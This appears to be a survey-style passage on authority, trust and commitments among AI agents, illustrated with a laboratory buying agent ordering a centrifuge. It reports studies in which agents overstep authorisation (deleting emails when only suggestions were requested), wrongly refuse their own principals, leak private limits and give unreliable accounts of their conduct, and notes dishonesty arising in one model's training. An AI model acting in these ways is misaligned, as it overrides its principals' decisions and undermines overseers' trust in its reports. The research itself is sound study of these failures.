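An organisation chart shows who should have to take part in a decision, but the software may allow a different group to make it. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this difference. For each outcome that matters, the method finds the groups of participants that can bring it about only if every member takes part.

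Their example is a bank that owes a client compensation. In system A, the case handler has no access to payments. In system B, the case handler can pay directly. In system C, the case handler can only request a payment, which a separate payment reviewer has to approve.

| | Can the bank pay the client? | Who has to take part? | Case handler's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | No | – | 0 |
| System B | Yes | The case handler | 1 |
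| System C | Yes | The case handler and the payment reviewer | ½ |

Chen and colleagues calculate three measures from such groups. System Authority is the share of listed outcomes that the system can produce. Authority Separation is the average size of the smallest group that can produce each of those outcomes. Principal Authority is each participant's average score over all outcomes. For each outcome, a participant scores 1 divided by the size of the smallest group it belongs to, or 0 if it belongs to none. Moving from A to B raises System Authority from 0 to 1, and moving from B to C raises Authority Separation from 1 to 2.

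They applied these measures to three coding agents in 13 configurations, with a list of 599 outcomes such as deleting a file outside the workspace. OpenAI's Codex could produce nearly the same outcomes in its Full Access mode as in the modes where a user or a second model reviews some requests. Despite the mode's name, the main change was that Codex could produce all of these outcomes alone, up from 53%.

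The same analysis would be useful for the laboratory. Under the MOISE+ specification, a 7,200-euro order requires both the buying agent and the approving agent. But if the buying agent also holds a payment card without a limit, the smallest group that can place the order is the buying agent alone. Without such a card, adding a second approving agent increases the smallest group to three if both approvers have to approve. If either can approve, the group stays at two, and the laboratory has one more agent whose mistake could let a bad order through.

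The measures cover what is possible, not whether it is legitimate or likely. A reviewer that approves everything counts as much as a careful one if the system requires its approval. The scores also depend on which outcomes are listed, and each outcome has equal weight, so losing a draft could count as much as leaking a password.

### Do formal roles suit open-ended work?

Gürcan and Challenger object that formal roles are poorly suited to open-ended interaction. Their objection has some force, because a protocol can admit only the messages that its designer foresaw. If a supplier wants to ask whether the centrifuge will fit through the laboratory door, an electronic institution with no message for that question would block it.

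Dochkina's experiments seem to support the objection. In one arrangement, a coordinating agent assigned roles to the other agents. In another, agents worked in a fixed order, read the earlier agents' output and chose their own roles. With 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, self-chosen roles scored 0.875 for quality and assigned roles 0.767, on a scale from 0.25 to 1, a gain of 14%. The gain was about 12% with two other models. Across the experiments, groups of eight agents invented 5,006 different roles.

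However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing roles, because the agents with assigned roles worked in parallel and could not read each other's finished work, which alone might explain the gap. Removing more structure lowered scores in a pilot with an older model, where agents that all chose roles at once scored 0.503, compared with 0.640 under a coordinator and 0.724 in the fixed order. Dochkina concludes that weaker models do better with fixed roles, because GLM-5 scored 0.519 when its agents organised themselves freely and 0.574 with fixed roles. But GLM-5 was also one of the models that gained about 12% from choosing roles in a fixed order, so the result seems to depend on the procedure as well as the model.

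More importantly, Dochkina's roles determined who did which part of the work. A language model graded the answers for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical use, but not for whether an agent was entitled to commit anyone's money. Agents can be free to decide who researches suppliers and who compares prices even when only one of them has the power to authorise the purchase.

This suggests using formal roles only for acts that need official effect. The buying agent and the supplier can discuss doors, warranties and delivery in whatever words they like. The order changes status only when the approving agent sends a structured declaration. If the approving agent writes "Fine by me if they include the warranty", a language model can recognise this as a conditional yes and ask for the declaration once the supplier agrees. The model should not record the sentence as an authorisation, because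 the condition might never be met.

Gürcan and Challenger see institutional roles as a complement to an agent's persona. The designer still has to foresee which acts need a formal rule and who can perform them when the usual agent is absent. For example, the designer might name a deputy who can give approval if a freezer fails at night and the usual approver is away.

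## Unequal relationships between particular agents

A deputy for the approving agent takes over the power to authorise orders, but not what the approving agent has learned about particular suppliers, because that knowledge belongs to the agent's relationship with each supplier. A relationship can differ in each direction. For example, the buying agent may trust a supplier's delivery dates more than the supplier trusts the laboratory to pay on time. Relationships also change with the parties' history.

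### Dependence and power

*On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sichman and Demazeau, 2001) defines one basic form of inequality, dependence. An agent depends on another if the other can help it achieve one of its goals or prevent it from doing so. The definition builds on *A Social Reasoning Mechanism Based On Dependence Networks* (Sichman, Conte and colleagues, 1994).

An agent works out whether it depends on another from what it knows about everyone's goals, actions, resources and plans. The buying agent's goal is to get a centrifuge, and its plan needs someone to deliver one. The supplier can do this but the buying agent can't, so the buying agent depends on the supplier for that goal. If the laboratory decides to borrow a centrifuge from a neighbour instead, the dependence ends, even though the supplier hasn't changed.

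Dependence often runs both ways, though rarely to the same degree. The supplier needs customers' money, so it also has a reason to trade. If the next-best offer for the centrifuge is 700 euros higher, a failed deal would cost the laboratory 700 euros, while the supplier might lose 400 euros of profit. The supplier can therefore hold out for a better price, though it can't impose a duty on the laboratory, as someone with institutional power could. Castelfranchi (2015), in *Some Issues on Power Cognitive Foundation, Complex Dynamics, Social Functions*, analyses how an agent's own powers create "power over" others and argues that power left to itself necessarily tends towards inequality.

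Agents act on what they believe about their dependence on each other, and those beliefs may be wrong. *Exploiting Social Reasoning to Deal with Agency Level Inconsistency* (1995) compares the conclusions that two agents reach about this dependence. In some cases, a mismatch shows that their models of each other are inconsistent. If a buying agent concludes that it needs a supplier, but the supplier's agent concludes that the buyer has no such need, one of them may have missed a rival offer. Sharing information could correct the error, but a supplier that benefits from the buyer's mistake has little reason to share. Its claim that an item is the last one in stock may be true, or it may be an attempt to make the buyer feel more dependent than it is.

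### Other inequalities

Each agent in a relationship can know things the other doesn't. For example, a supplier's agent knows the stock and the supplier's lowest acceptable price, while the buying agent knows the budget and the competing quotes. A single score for which agent knows more would not show which facts each one knows.

Trust is a belief about how the other party will behave. In *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, Falcone and Castelfranchi add such beliefs to the links of a dependence network. The combination is useful because a buyer may depend heavily on a supplier it doesn't trust, for example when only one company makes a part. The buyer might then insist on inspecting the goods before it pays.

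Influence is how much one party's opinions change what the other does. It can exceed what trust would justify, such as when a supplier's agent gives good technical advice and the buyer starts following its advice on price too.

A party's vulnerability is how much harm the other party could do to it. A laboratory that pays in advance is vulnerable even to a supplier it could easily replace. The stakes are higher when one party is a person. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Combodied Agents* that long interaction with a personal agent may lead to dependence and manipulation, especially for minors and vulnerable users.

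Finally, an agent may act for one party, its principal, and deal with another, its counterparty. The buying agent's principal is the laboratory, and its counterparty is the supplier. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) takes five duties towards a principal from agency law. The agent must not accept terms worse than the principal's limit (loyalty), must ask before exceeding its authority (obedience), and must keep the principal's sensitive facts and limit private (confidentiality). It must also make no false claims on the principal's behalf (candour) and keep pursuing the available remedies when the other side stonewalls (diligence).

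### A relationship as data

A directed graph can store all this. Each party is a node, and the arrow from one party to another holds values that may differ from those on the arrow back. After five orders from the same supplier, the buying agent's model might look like this while it waits for the centrifuge:

| | Buying agent towards supplier's agent | Supplier's agent towards buying agent |
|---|---|---|
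| Dependence | A refusal would have cost 700 euros | A lost sale would have cost about 400 euros (estimate) |
| Private information | Budget and competing quotes | Stock and lowest acceptable price |
| Trust | 0.71 on delivery dates | 0.57 on prompt payment (estimate) |
| Influence | Follows its advice on technical fit, but not on price | Rarely changes its terms on request |
| Vulnerability | Has paid a deposit of 1,500 euros | Will be owed 5,700 euros after delivery |
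| Acts for | The laboratory | The supplier |

Some values in the last column are estimates because the buying agent can't see the records of the supplier's agent. The supplier's agent keeps its own graph, which may differ from the buying agent's.

The trust values come from a simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession. If the other party has kept to its terms k times out of n, then:

trust = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

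A new supplier starts with a score of 0.5. Four on-time deliveries raise it to 0.83, and a late fifth lowers it to 0.71. The laboratory has paid three of its five invoices on time, so its score is 0.57. The software should update these scores from delivery dates and bank records. If it used messages instead, the supplier's agent could raise its own score by describing itself as reliable.

A formula this simple has to be applied with judgment. If a port strike delayed the fifth delivery, the delay is weak evidence that the next one will be late, so the record should include the reason. The software also has to separate the supplier's history from its agent's. If the supplier switches its agent to a new language model, the warehouse's punctuality still counts, but the old agent's record of good technical advice may not.

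Gürcan and Challenger propose inserting part of this record into the prompt before each decision, but whether that improves the agent's conduct depends on how the inserted text affects the language model's output.

### Stating a relationship in the prompt

In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (August 2026) added stated relationships to agents' system prompts and changed nothing else about the task. They tested three kinds of relationship: attitude (how favourably an agent regards another), trust (how much it believes the other's statements) and influence (how it responds to the other's opinions and proposals). Each relationship had a score of +1 or −1. For example, one prompt told an agent called John that his attitude towards Kate and hers towards him were both 1, and that he should consider these attitudes in all his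 decisions. The measure λ is the share of relationships that are positive.

One task was a fishing game that lasted up to 12 months. With a stock h and a total catch R, the next month's stock was:

h′ = min{2(h − R), 100}

Agents could therefore take half the stock each month without reducing it. If the stock is 100, catching 50 leaves 50 fish, which double back to 100, while catching 60 leaves 40, which double to only 80. The game ended early if the stock fell below 5. Groups of three or five agents first chose their catches privately, then saw everyone's choices and talked. Shen and colleagues combined survival, overfishing, total catch and equality into a single score.

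In the other task, a debate, three different models answered a question independently, then revised their answers twice after seeing the others' responses. Some questions came from opinion polls and had no correct answer. The factual ones came from two difficult multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. One team consisted of GPT models and the other of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

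The table counts comparisons across models or teams, kinds of tie and, for the factual questions, the two tests. The fishing results are for three agents unless the table gives another number.

| Comparison | Fishing score | Consensus on opinion questions | Accuracy on factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ties positive, against all negative | Clearly higher in 10 of 12 | Higher in 6 of 6 | Higher in all 6 for the open-weight team, mixed for the GPT team |
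| All ties positive, against no stated relationship | Depends on the model (five agents) | Higher in 2 of 6 | Lower in 10 of 12 |
| All ties neutral, against no stated relationship | Lower in 11 of 12 | Higher in 4 of 6 | Lower in 12 of 12 |

Friendly agents conserved fish better than hostile ones, but designers can't assume that adding friendly ties will help. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with all-positive ties as with none. Llama 3.3 70B gained 41.0 points from positive influence when the ties formed a chain, but only 0.3 points when they formed a tree.

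Positive ties could also lead agents to agree on wrong answers. When the open-weight team had influence ties on MMLU-Pro, switching them from negative to positive raised the share of initial disagreements that ended in consensus from 33.8% to 76.9%, but the share of consensus answers that were correct fell from 66.9% to 58.4%. As a result, all three agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer in 32.0% of initial disagreements, up from 11.2%.

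Neutral ties lowered accuracy too, in all 12 comparisons, although a neutral tie gives an agent no reason to change its mind. Part of the loss under positive ties may therefore come from mentioning relationships at all. This gives the laboratory a reason to insert only the information a decision needs, such as "one of this supplier's five deliveries was late", and to check that the addition helps.

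The experiment does not test authority, because every tie was symmetric. If John had influence over Kate, she had the same influence over him. Shen and colleagues note that directed authority needs separate study. Each agent also knew every tie, and the scores never changed and were not based on past interactions. The models tested, including GPT-4.1, were much less capable than the best models of 2026.

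### Serving users with different authority

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a directed relationship in which one assistant serves several users, whose authority ranges from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for an executive. In one scenario, a chief executive orders development of a new model to stop, while an engineer asks for it to continue. The assistant must accept the right instructions and carry them out.

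The best of the 26 models were good at choosing which instructions to follow. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9. Carrying out the chosen instructions was harder when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 94.2% when users' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted.

In a further test of four older models, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to the user with the most junior title and explained that authority followed ownership of the task. Three models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%. The model seems to have relied partly on what a title usually implies. A record of authority should state what each person may decide, so that the model doesn't have to infer it from a title such as "intern" or "director".

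Another scenario involved access to confidential information, such as salaries. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed anything to the wrong person, with a privacy score of 99.9, but it scored only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, at 84.1, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GLM-5.3 did well on both, with 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for helpfulness.

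Keeping track of several people is itself difficult. When four models had to arrange a meeting, their success rate rose by 15 to 32 points if a single organiser spoke for all the participants, even with the same constraints. *Harness-MU* (2026) moves part of this work out of the model and into a harness that enforces hard limits on privacy and authority for each user.

### Loyalty to one side

A negotiating agent should not help both parties equally. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) give the example of an agent selling a car for 15,000 dollars, whose seller has privately told it that she would accept 12,000. If a buyer asks for her lowest price and the agent reveals it, the agent has helped the wrong person. It can also fail her by giving in to pressure or hinting that she is in a hurry to sell. Refusing to summarise her own notes for her would be a failure too, because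 the agent would be treating its principal as an opponent.

Li and Shi counted all these failures as harm. Nine of the 13 models they tested had harm rates of at most 19.5%, GLM-4.6 reached 46.0%, and the other three ranged from 53.6% for GPT-5 mini to 75.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. These three caused harm mostly by wrongly refusing requests, which they did in 67% of runs. They leaked information in only 3% of runs, less often than the nine better models, which wrongly refused in 14% and leaked in 12%.

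The researchers then wrote seven rules for the system prompt. One required an agent's public offers to stay inside the principal's private limit and never equal it. If the laboratory will pay at most 7,500 euros, for example, the buying agent should not open with 7,500. The rules cut Qwen3-32B's harm rate from 25% to 12% in a single set of runs, but they made the three over-cautious models refuse even more often.

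The problem arose partly because agents confused the two parties. On 12 test items, an agent given the rules wrongly refused its own principal in 9 runs. Adding a tag to each message that identified the reader as the principal or a third party reduced this to 3 runs. The tag supplies one field of the relationship model, and it helped even when the counterparty tried to forge it.

Li and Shi conclude that there is a structural trade-off between leaking and over-refusal. They cite Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus, where training Opus 4.7 to withstand adversarial agents contributed to dishonesty, and removing that training left Opus 4.8 easier to scam. But their own attempts to escape the trade-off mostly involved retraining models with 8 billion parameters, which is weak evidence about larger models. GLM-5.3 scored high on both privacy and helpfulness in Yang and colleagues' test, which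 suggests that the trade-off is less rigid than Li and Shi conclude, at least for access control. Li and Shi's test also used language models as the counterparties, and people may be harder to resist.

### Staying within what the principal granted

An agent can be loyal and still do more than its principal asked. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhiping Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent which emails she could delete. The agent makes a sensible list and also deletes some of the emails. She loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions.

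Their test, AuthorizationBench, represents each task as a contract:

A = (I, C, O)

I is the instruction, C the criteria for completing the task, and O the actions that would exceed the authorisation. The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 real cases and ran each with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The software did not block unauthorised actions, so the results reflect the agents' choices. Every task could also be completed using only authorised actions.

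Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for one setup of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. The rate was almost the same among completed tasks (19.1%), so completing a task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authority. Reasoning effort made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). In matched tasks, agents exceeded their authorisation more often under ordinary pressures than under malicious instructions (23.5% against 17.6%).

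Agents that consulted the principal before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of task, but it doesn't prove that asking prevents violations, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the boundary is easier to notice. The true violation rate may also be higher than 19.2%, since the test counts only the actions listed in O. A laboratory that wants its buying agent to recommend a centrifuge without ordering one should word the request carefully and also withhold the ability to order.

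### Why a single ranking is not enough

Developers commonly handle conflicting instructions by ranking them, typically with the system prompt above the user and the user above tool output. Jingyu Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, extend this to any number of levels by tagging each instruction with a privilege value. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher privilege.

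On 853 tasks with up to 12 levels, the best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every applicable instruction in only 42.7% of cases. Accuracy generally fell as levels and conflicts increased, even though the number of instructions to satisfy stayed the same. Expressing the same ranking differently in the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on coding tasks by 8.4 points. More reasoning raised its coding score from 15.5% to 60.9%, so models released since that spring may do considerably better. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) points out that tests with only two instructions can't determine what a model does when three or more conflict.

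Even a model that followed rankings perfectly would have a problem if each person had only one rank. Suppose the laboratory's director decides what to buy, while its safety officer decides how much of each chemical the building may hold. The director asks the buying agent for 20 litres of solvent, and the safety officer sets a limit of 5. Let v be each person's rank. Purchasing decisions require v(director) > v(safety officer), but storage decisions require v(safety officer) > v(director). No pair of numbers satisfies both. The system needs a value v(person, matter), which can differ from one subject to the next:

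authority(director, buying agent, purchasing)

authority(safety officer, buying agent, chemical storage)

Zhang and colleagues' method allows this because it assigns values to instructions, not to people. The harness could give the safety officer's message a high value when it is about storage and a low one when it is about prices. But the method assumes someone has already supplied the right values. To supply them, the harness needs a record of who has authority over whom on which matters, and the ranking only passes the result to the model.

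A ranking also puts one person above the other even when the agent may need to satisfy both. Buying the solvent involves both purchasing and storage, so the buying agent could order 5 litres now and ask the director about the rest. Yang and colleagues themselves used a list of authorised people for each resource, instead of a ranking, to control access to confidential information. They describe the fixed hierarchy in their other test as a feature of the benchmark, not a recommendation, and suggest that real systems derive authority from ownership, delegation and consent. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* that the right to cancel a promise depends on the speaker's relation to that particular promise rather than on rank.

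## Commitments: how an obligation is created, changed and ended

A system can make the right to cancel depend on a particular promise only if it represents that promise separately, with its own parties and history. So far, "commitment" has meant an obligation to another party, but in an older AI sense of the word, an agent is committed only to its own plans.

### Intending and owing

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) analyses intention by specifying when an agent can drop a goal. According to Agent Communications Vault's summary of the paper, the agent pursues the goal until it achieves it, knows it is impossible or no longer finds it relevant. Suppose the buying agent intends to have a centrifuge delivered by Friday but decides on Wednesday that the date no longer matters. It can then drop the goal without giving anyone grounds for complaint.

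If the buying agent has promised the laboratory a delivery by Friday, changing its mind does not release it from the promise. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh calls an agent's attachment to its own plans a psychological commitment and an obligation from one agent to another a social commitment. Singh credits Castelfranchi with the argument that social relationships cannot be reduced to the parties' mental states. From here on, "commitment" means a social commitment.

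Singh gives the example of a friend who promises a ride to the airport and does not turn up. The promise is broken, and we can tell this without knowing what the friend was thinking. The friend may be trustworthy and may have had an emergency, but that only affects how much we blame them.

An agent can also commit to something without having the goal of doing it. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a 100-seat plane is committed to every passenger, but it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. It expects some to miss the flight, and if 20 do, it breaks no commitment.

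Earlier researchers tried to define commitments in terms of mutual belief, in which both parties believe something, believe that the other believes it, and so on without end. Singh objects that if Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, the offer stands even if neither of them believes that Bianca will go through with it. Bianca would also still be bound by her offer if a doubt at the hundredth level ("she believes that I believe that she believes...") meant that they no longer had a mutual belief.

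The outside test suits language-model agents because their accounts of their own conduct can be unreliable. The laboratory can check its delivery log and the clock without asking what the buying agent intended.

### The parts of a commitment

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). Agent x, the debtor, is committed to agent y, the creditor, to bring about p within the group G. Later work usually leaves G out of the formula and splits p into a condition r and a promised result u:

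C(x, y, r, u)

This means that x is committed to y that if r holds, u will hold. The promise of Friday delivery, with the context put back in, looks like this:

| Part | The Friday promise |
|---|---|
| Debtor | The buying agent |
| Creditor | The laboratory |
| Condition | The approving agent authorises the order by noon on Tuesday |
| Promised result | The centrifuge is in the laboratory by 5 p.m. on Friday |
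| Context | The university, whose purchasing rules apply |

The creditor is the party to whom the promise is made, who may not be the one who benefits. When a shipper promises a merchant to deliver a parcel to a customer, the merchant is the creditor. Similarly, one research group may be waiting for the centrifuge, but the buying agent made its promise to the laboratory, so the group cannot release the agent from its promise unless the laboratory's rules give the group that right.

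The context is the organisation in which the parties deal with each other, such as eBay for a buyer and a seller. It supplies the background rules and settles disputes.

The result promised in a commitment needs careful wording. Singh points out that a commitment to make the sky green differs from one to make it appear green to the creditor. If the buying agent had promised that the laboratory would sign for the centrifuge by Friday, it could have broken its promise because nobody was at the front desk.

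A condition can have several parts. Singh, in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, gives a rule for this, here without the names of the parties:

C(r ∧ s, u) ∧ r → C(s, u)

In one example, a pharmacy promises to deliver medicine if a customer pays and shows a prescription. Once the customer shows the prescription, the pharmacy is committed to deliver if the customer pays. When the whole condition has been met, the debtor (here, the pharmacy) owes the result unconditionally, and the commitment is called "detached". Another rule, u → ¬C(r, u), where r is the condition and u is the result, ends the active commitment as soon as the result holds.

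An agent can also commit to a factual claim. If the supplier's agent states that the centrifuge fits through the laboratory door, it has to stand by that statement but doesn't have to do anything further. Singh calls this a dialectical commitment, and calls a promise to act a practical commitment.

### Six operations

The 1999 paper defines six operations on commitments:

| Operation | Effect | Who may perform it |
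|---|---|---|
| Create | Brings the commitment into being | The debtor |
| Discharge | Fulfils it | The debtor, by bringing about the result |
| Cancel | Revokes it | The debtor, subject to the group's policies |
| Release | Ends it without success or failure | The creditor or the context |
| Delegate | Passes it to a new debtor | The new debtor or the context |
| Assign | Passes it to a new creditor | The present creditor, if authorised, or the context |

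An agent can perform most of these operations just by sending the right message. The exception is discharge, which requires the agent to do what it promised, so a message is enough only if the promise was to send one. A buying agent that promised to deliver a centrifuge does not discharge that commitment by reporting delivery while the centrifuge is still in a warehouse.

Cancellation and release both free the debtor, so software could easily confuse them. But the laboratory gives up its claim voluntarily when it releases the buying agent, whereas a buying agent that cancels takes that claim away. Singh would let debtors cancel at will and leave the context, such as a marketplace, to deal with the consequences. If a tsunami destroys a merchant's factory and the merchant cancels an order and refunds the customer, the marketplace may impose no penalty. If the merchant cancels because the price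 has gone up, the marketplace may revoke the merchant's credentials.

### The states of a commitment

Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, describe eight states:

| State | How a commitment gets there |
|---|---|
| Null | Nobody has created it yet |
| Conditional | The debtor creates it before the condition is true |
| Detached | The condition comes true, or was already true at creation |
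| Pending | The debtor suspends it, and may later reactivate it |
| Satisfied | The result comes about, whether or not the condition did |
| Violated | The condition came true but the result no longer can, or the debtor cancels after the condition came true |
| Expired | The condition can no longer come true |
| Terminated | The debtor cancels before the condition comes true, or the creditor releases the debtor |

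The last four states are final. The effect of a cancellation depends on its timing. The buying agent can withdraw its promise on Monday without breaking it, but once the approving agent has authorised the order, cancelling is a violation, even though Friday is days away.

Telang and colleagues put each deadline inside a commitment's condition or result. For example, the statement "The package has arrived by 11 a.m." is false at first. It becomes permanently true if the package arrives in time, and permanently false if 11 a.m. passes without a package. A program can therefore distinguish a delivery that hasn't happened yet from one that is too late.

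### From Monday to Friday

On Monday the buying agent makes the promise in the table above. On Wednesday it places the order and asks the supplier's agent to take over the promise. In the delegation pattern from *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009), this request alone binds nobody. The supplier's agent becomes a debtor only when it sends its own promise to the laboratory. Chopra and Singh assume it always does, but a real supplier needs to be able to refuse.

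| Time | Event | Buying agent's commitment | Supplier's agent's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The buying agent promises delivery if the order is authorised | Conditional | None |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | The approving agent authorises the order | Detached | None |
| Wednesday | The supplier's agent promises the laboratory the same delivery | Detached | Detached |
| Friday, 3 p.m. | If the centrifuge arrives | Satisfied | Satisfied |
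| Friday, 5 p.m. | If it has not arrived | Violated | Violated |

After Wednesday the laboratory has two debtors, the buying agent and the supplier. The buying agent still owes Friday delivery, but it no longer has to arrange it itself. If the centrifuge arrives, both commitments end, because the promised result has been achieved, no matter who achieved it. If it doesn't arrive, the buying agent can't use the fact that delivery was the supplier's job as a defense.

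Chopra and Singh also describe delegation without responsibility, in which the old debtor sends the creditor a cancellation as well. By Wednesday, however, the order has its authorisation, so cancelling would be a violation under Telang and colleagues' rules. The buying agent should instead ask the laboratory to release it from the commitment. It could also suspend the commitment and reactivate it if the supplier fails, but this is risky for the laboratory because a suspended commitment cannot be violated in Telang and colleagues' diagram. A buying agent that never reactivated its commitment would therefore not violate it.

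A release covers only the commitment it names. If the laboratory decides on Thursday that it doesn't want the centrifuge and releases the buying agent, the supplier's agent still owes delivery under its own promise, so the laboratory has to release both agents.

If nothing is delivered by Friday, the buying agent may also face a penalty. Telang and colleagues separate penalties from the commitment and have the context impose them under its own rules.

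### Messages and protocols

Commitments can also be used to define what messages mean. A seller's offer creates a commitment to supply the goods if the buyer accepts. The acceptance commits the buyer to pay and detaches the seller's commitment.

The commitment a message creates, if any, depends on the setting. Singh notes that a stockbroker's quote only reports the last known price, while a merchant's quote can be an offer to sell. Between businesses, that offer might stand for 30 days, but an airline's quoted fare might last only a minute. An agent that treats every quote as an offer will think it can buy at prices nobody has promised.

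A traditional protocol fixes the order of messages, for example request, shipment, payment. A protocol based on commitments can instead define compliance by the outcome, so that an agent complies if it eventually discharges every detached commitment in which it is the debtor. Suppose the supplier commits to deliver if the laboratory pays, and the laboratory commits to pay if the supplier delivers. Either can act first, and the other must then do its part.

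But if both wait, neither breaks a promise and nothing happens. Singh shows how to avoid this by making one commitment the condition of another:

C(supplier, laboratory, C(laboratory, supplier, delivered, paid), delivered)

The supplier will deliver if the laboratory commits to pay on delivery. Once the laboratory makes that promise, the supplier has to act first.

Agents still need to know which messages they can send and when. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) specifies this through the information each message requires. In its Flexible Purchase protocol, the buyer's request creates an order number and names an item. The shipment and payment messages each need both of these but don't need each other, so the buyer can pay before the seller ships, afterwards or at the same time. A checking program found 12 complete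 sequences of sending and receiving, where a fixed script might allow one. It also detected that a faulty version of the protocol let both the buyer and the seller set the field "paid".

### When messages cross

The creditor and the debtor may each keep their own record of a commitment, and the two records can diverge even if both agents work perfectly. In one of Chopra and Singh's examples, Bookie offers Alice a book for $12. Alice rejects the offer, but Bookie, having heard nothing, repeats it before her rejection arrives. Bookie then receives the rejection and concludes that there is no offer, while Alice receives the repeated offer and concludes that she can still buy the book.

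Agents could wait for each other to confirm every change, but a debtor would then need the creditor's approval before it could cancel. Chopra and Singh's remedy changes how agents interpret the messages:

- A repeated promise has no effect if the same or a stronger promise has held before. Alice therefore ignores the second offer. To make it again, Bookie has to give it a new order number.
- A release or cancellation also removes any weaker promises between the same parties. It has no effect if a strictly stronger promise still holds.
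- If a release arrives before the promise it refers to, the agents treat the promise as having already been made and ended.
- A creditor who learns that the condition has come true must tell the debtor, and a debtor who learns that the result has come about must tell the creditor.
- The protocol specifies in advance which takes priority when a cancellation crosses with news that the condition has come true.

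The last rule could matter on Tuesday if the buying agent withdraws its promise just as the laboratory tells it that the order has been authorised. If the authorisation has priority, the buying agent must promise again, this time without the condition. If the withdrawal has priority, the laboratory must release the buying agent.

Chopra and Singh proved that these rules keep the records aligned, meaning that every commitment in the creditor's record is also in the debtor's. The debtor's record may contain extra commitments, since it does no harm if a debtor thinks it owes more than the creditor expects. The proof assumes that messages between two agents always arrive, and in the order sent. It applies only when no message is in transit and the agents have sent all the required notices.

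Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Generalized Commitment Alignment*, found a serious flaw in this remedy. If a customer pays for two books in separate deals, the logic merges the seller's two promises into one stronger promise of both books. The seller can then no longer cancel just one of the promises, and repairing the resulting mismatch can eliminate both. A large, busy company may also never have a moment when no messages are in transit.

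Their newer method assigns each commitment to a transaction. A cancellation or release permanently ends every commitment in its transaction. This removes the need for ordered delivery and for the priority rule. The laboratory could cancel the centrifuge without affecting its order for a freezer compressor. To be able to cancel only the centrifuge's spare rotor, it would have to put the rotor and the centrifuge in separate transactions.

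Agents can act dishonestly even when their records match. The 2009 paper notes that if payment takes priority over cancellation, Alice could see the cancellation, pay anyway and still claim the book. Agents that share a single record avoid most crossed messages, but they have to trust whoever runs it.

### Must the creditor accept?

Castelfranchi holds that a commitment exists only once the creditor has accepted it. Otherwise, a threat to harm someone would count as a commitment to that person. He also requires the creditor to want the promised result.

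Singh replies with the example of a professor who mails a student an offer of a research assistantship. The offer binds the professor once it is mailed, and the student can accept it later. If commitments began only with acceptance, the theory would need another name for what the professor owes before then. Singh adds that refusing a commitment would not stop a malicious agent from causing harm, and that a creditor who does not want a commitment can ignore it or release the debtor.

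Singh's version seems the better basis for software because a designer who wants the stricter version can still express it by making acceptance part of the condition. Singh also concedes that requiring acceptance is reasonable in some applications. Delegation without responsibility may well be one, because the laboratory might be left with a much less reliable debtor.

### Are all norms commitments?

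In the 1999 paper, Singh tried to define other normative concepts in terms of commitments. If x ought to do p as a member of group G, then x has a commitment to the group itself, which x cannot cancel:

O(x, G, p) = C(x, G, G, p)

The approval rule would become the buying agent's commitment to the laboratory not to place large orders without authorisation. A power would be a commitment by the group to change someone's duties or rights whenever its holder asks. This approach always specifies who is owed a duty, which the formula Op in standard deontic logic leaves out.

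Norms bind even agents that never agreed to them. Singh addressed this difficulty in 1999 by proposing that agents take on implicit commitments when they join a group or adopt a role. But Singh's later essay uses this point to distinguish commitments from obligations, because a commitment goes back to something the debtor communicated, whereas a designer can impose an obligation.

The definition of power has a deeper problem, because it reduces the approving agent's power to the laboratory's promise to act on its requests. The laboratory could break that promise, and the order would remain unauthorised. Under a counts-as rule, the approving agent's valid message authorises the order immediately, with no further step by the laboratory. *Extracting Normative Relationships from Business Contracts* (Gao and Singh, 2014) no longer reduces everything to commitments. It lists practical and dialectical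 commitments alongside authorisations, powers, prohibitions and sanctions.

A more modest reduction, which keeps institutional power separate, works better. Fornara and Colombetti's *Representation and Monitoring of Commitments and Norms using OWL* treats obligations and prohibitions as positive and negative commitments with deadlines. A norm or a message can create these commitments, and one program monitors them all. A statement such as "the payment is done before the end of the month" becomes true when the debtor pays on time. Until then, the program treats it as neither true nor false. If the month ends with no recorded payment, the program infers a violation.

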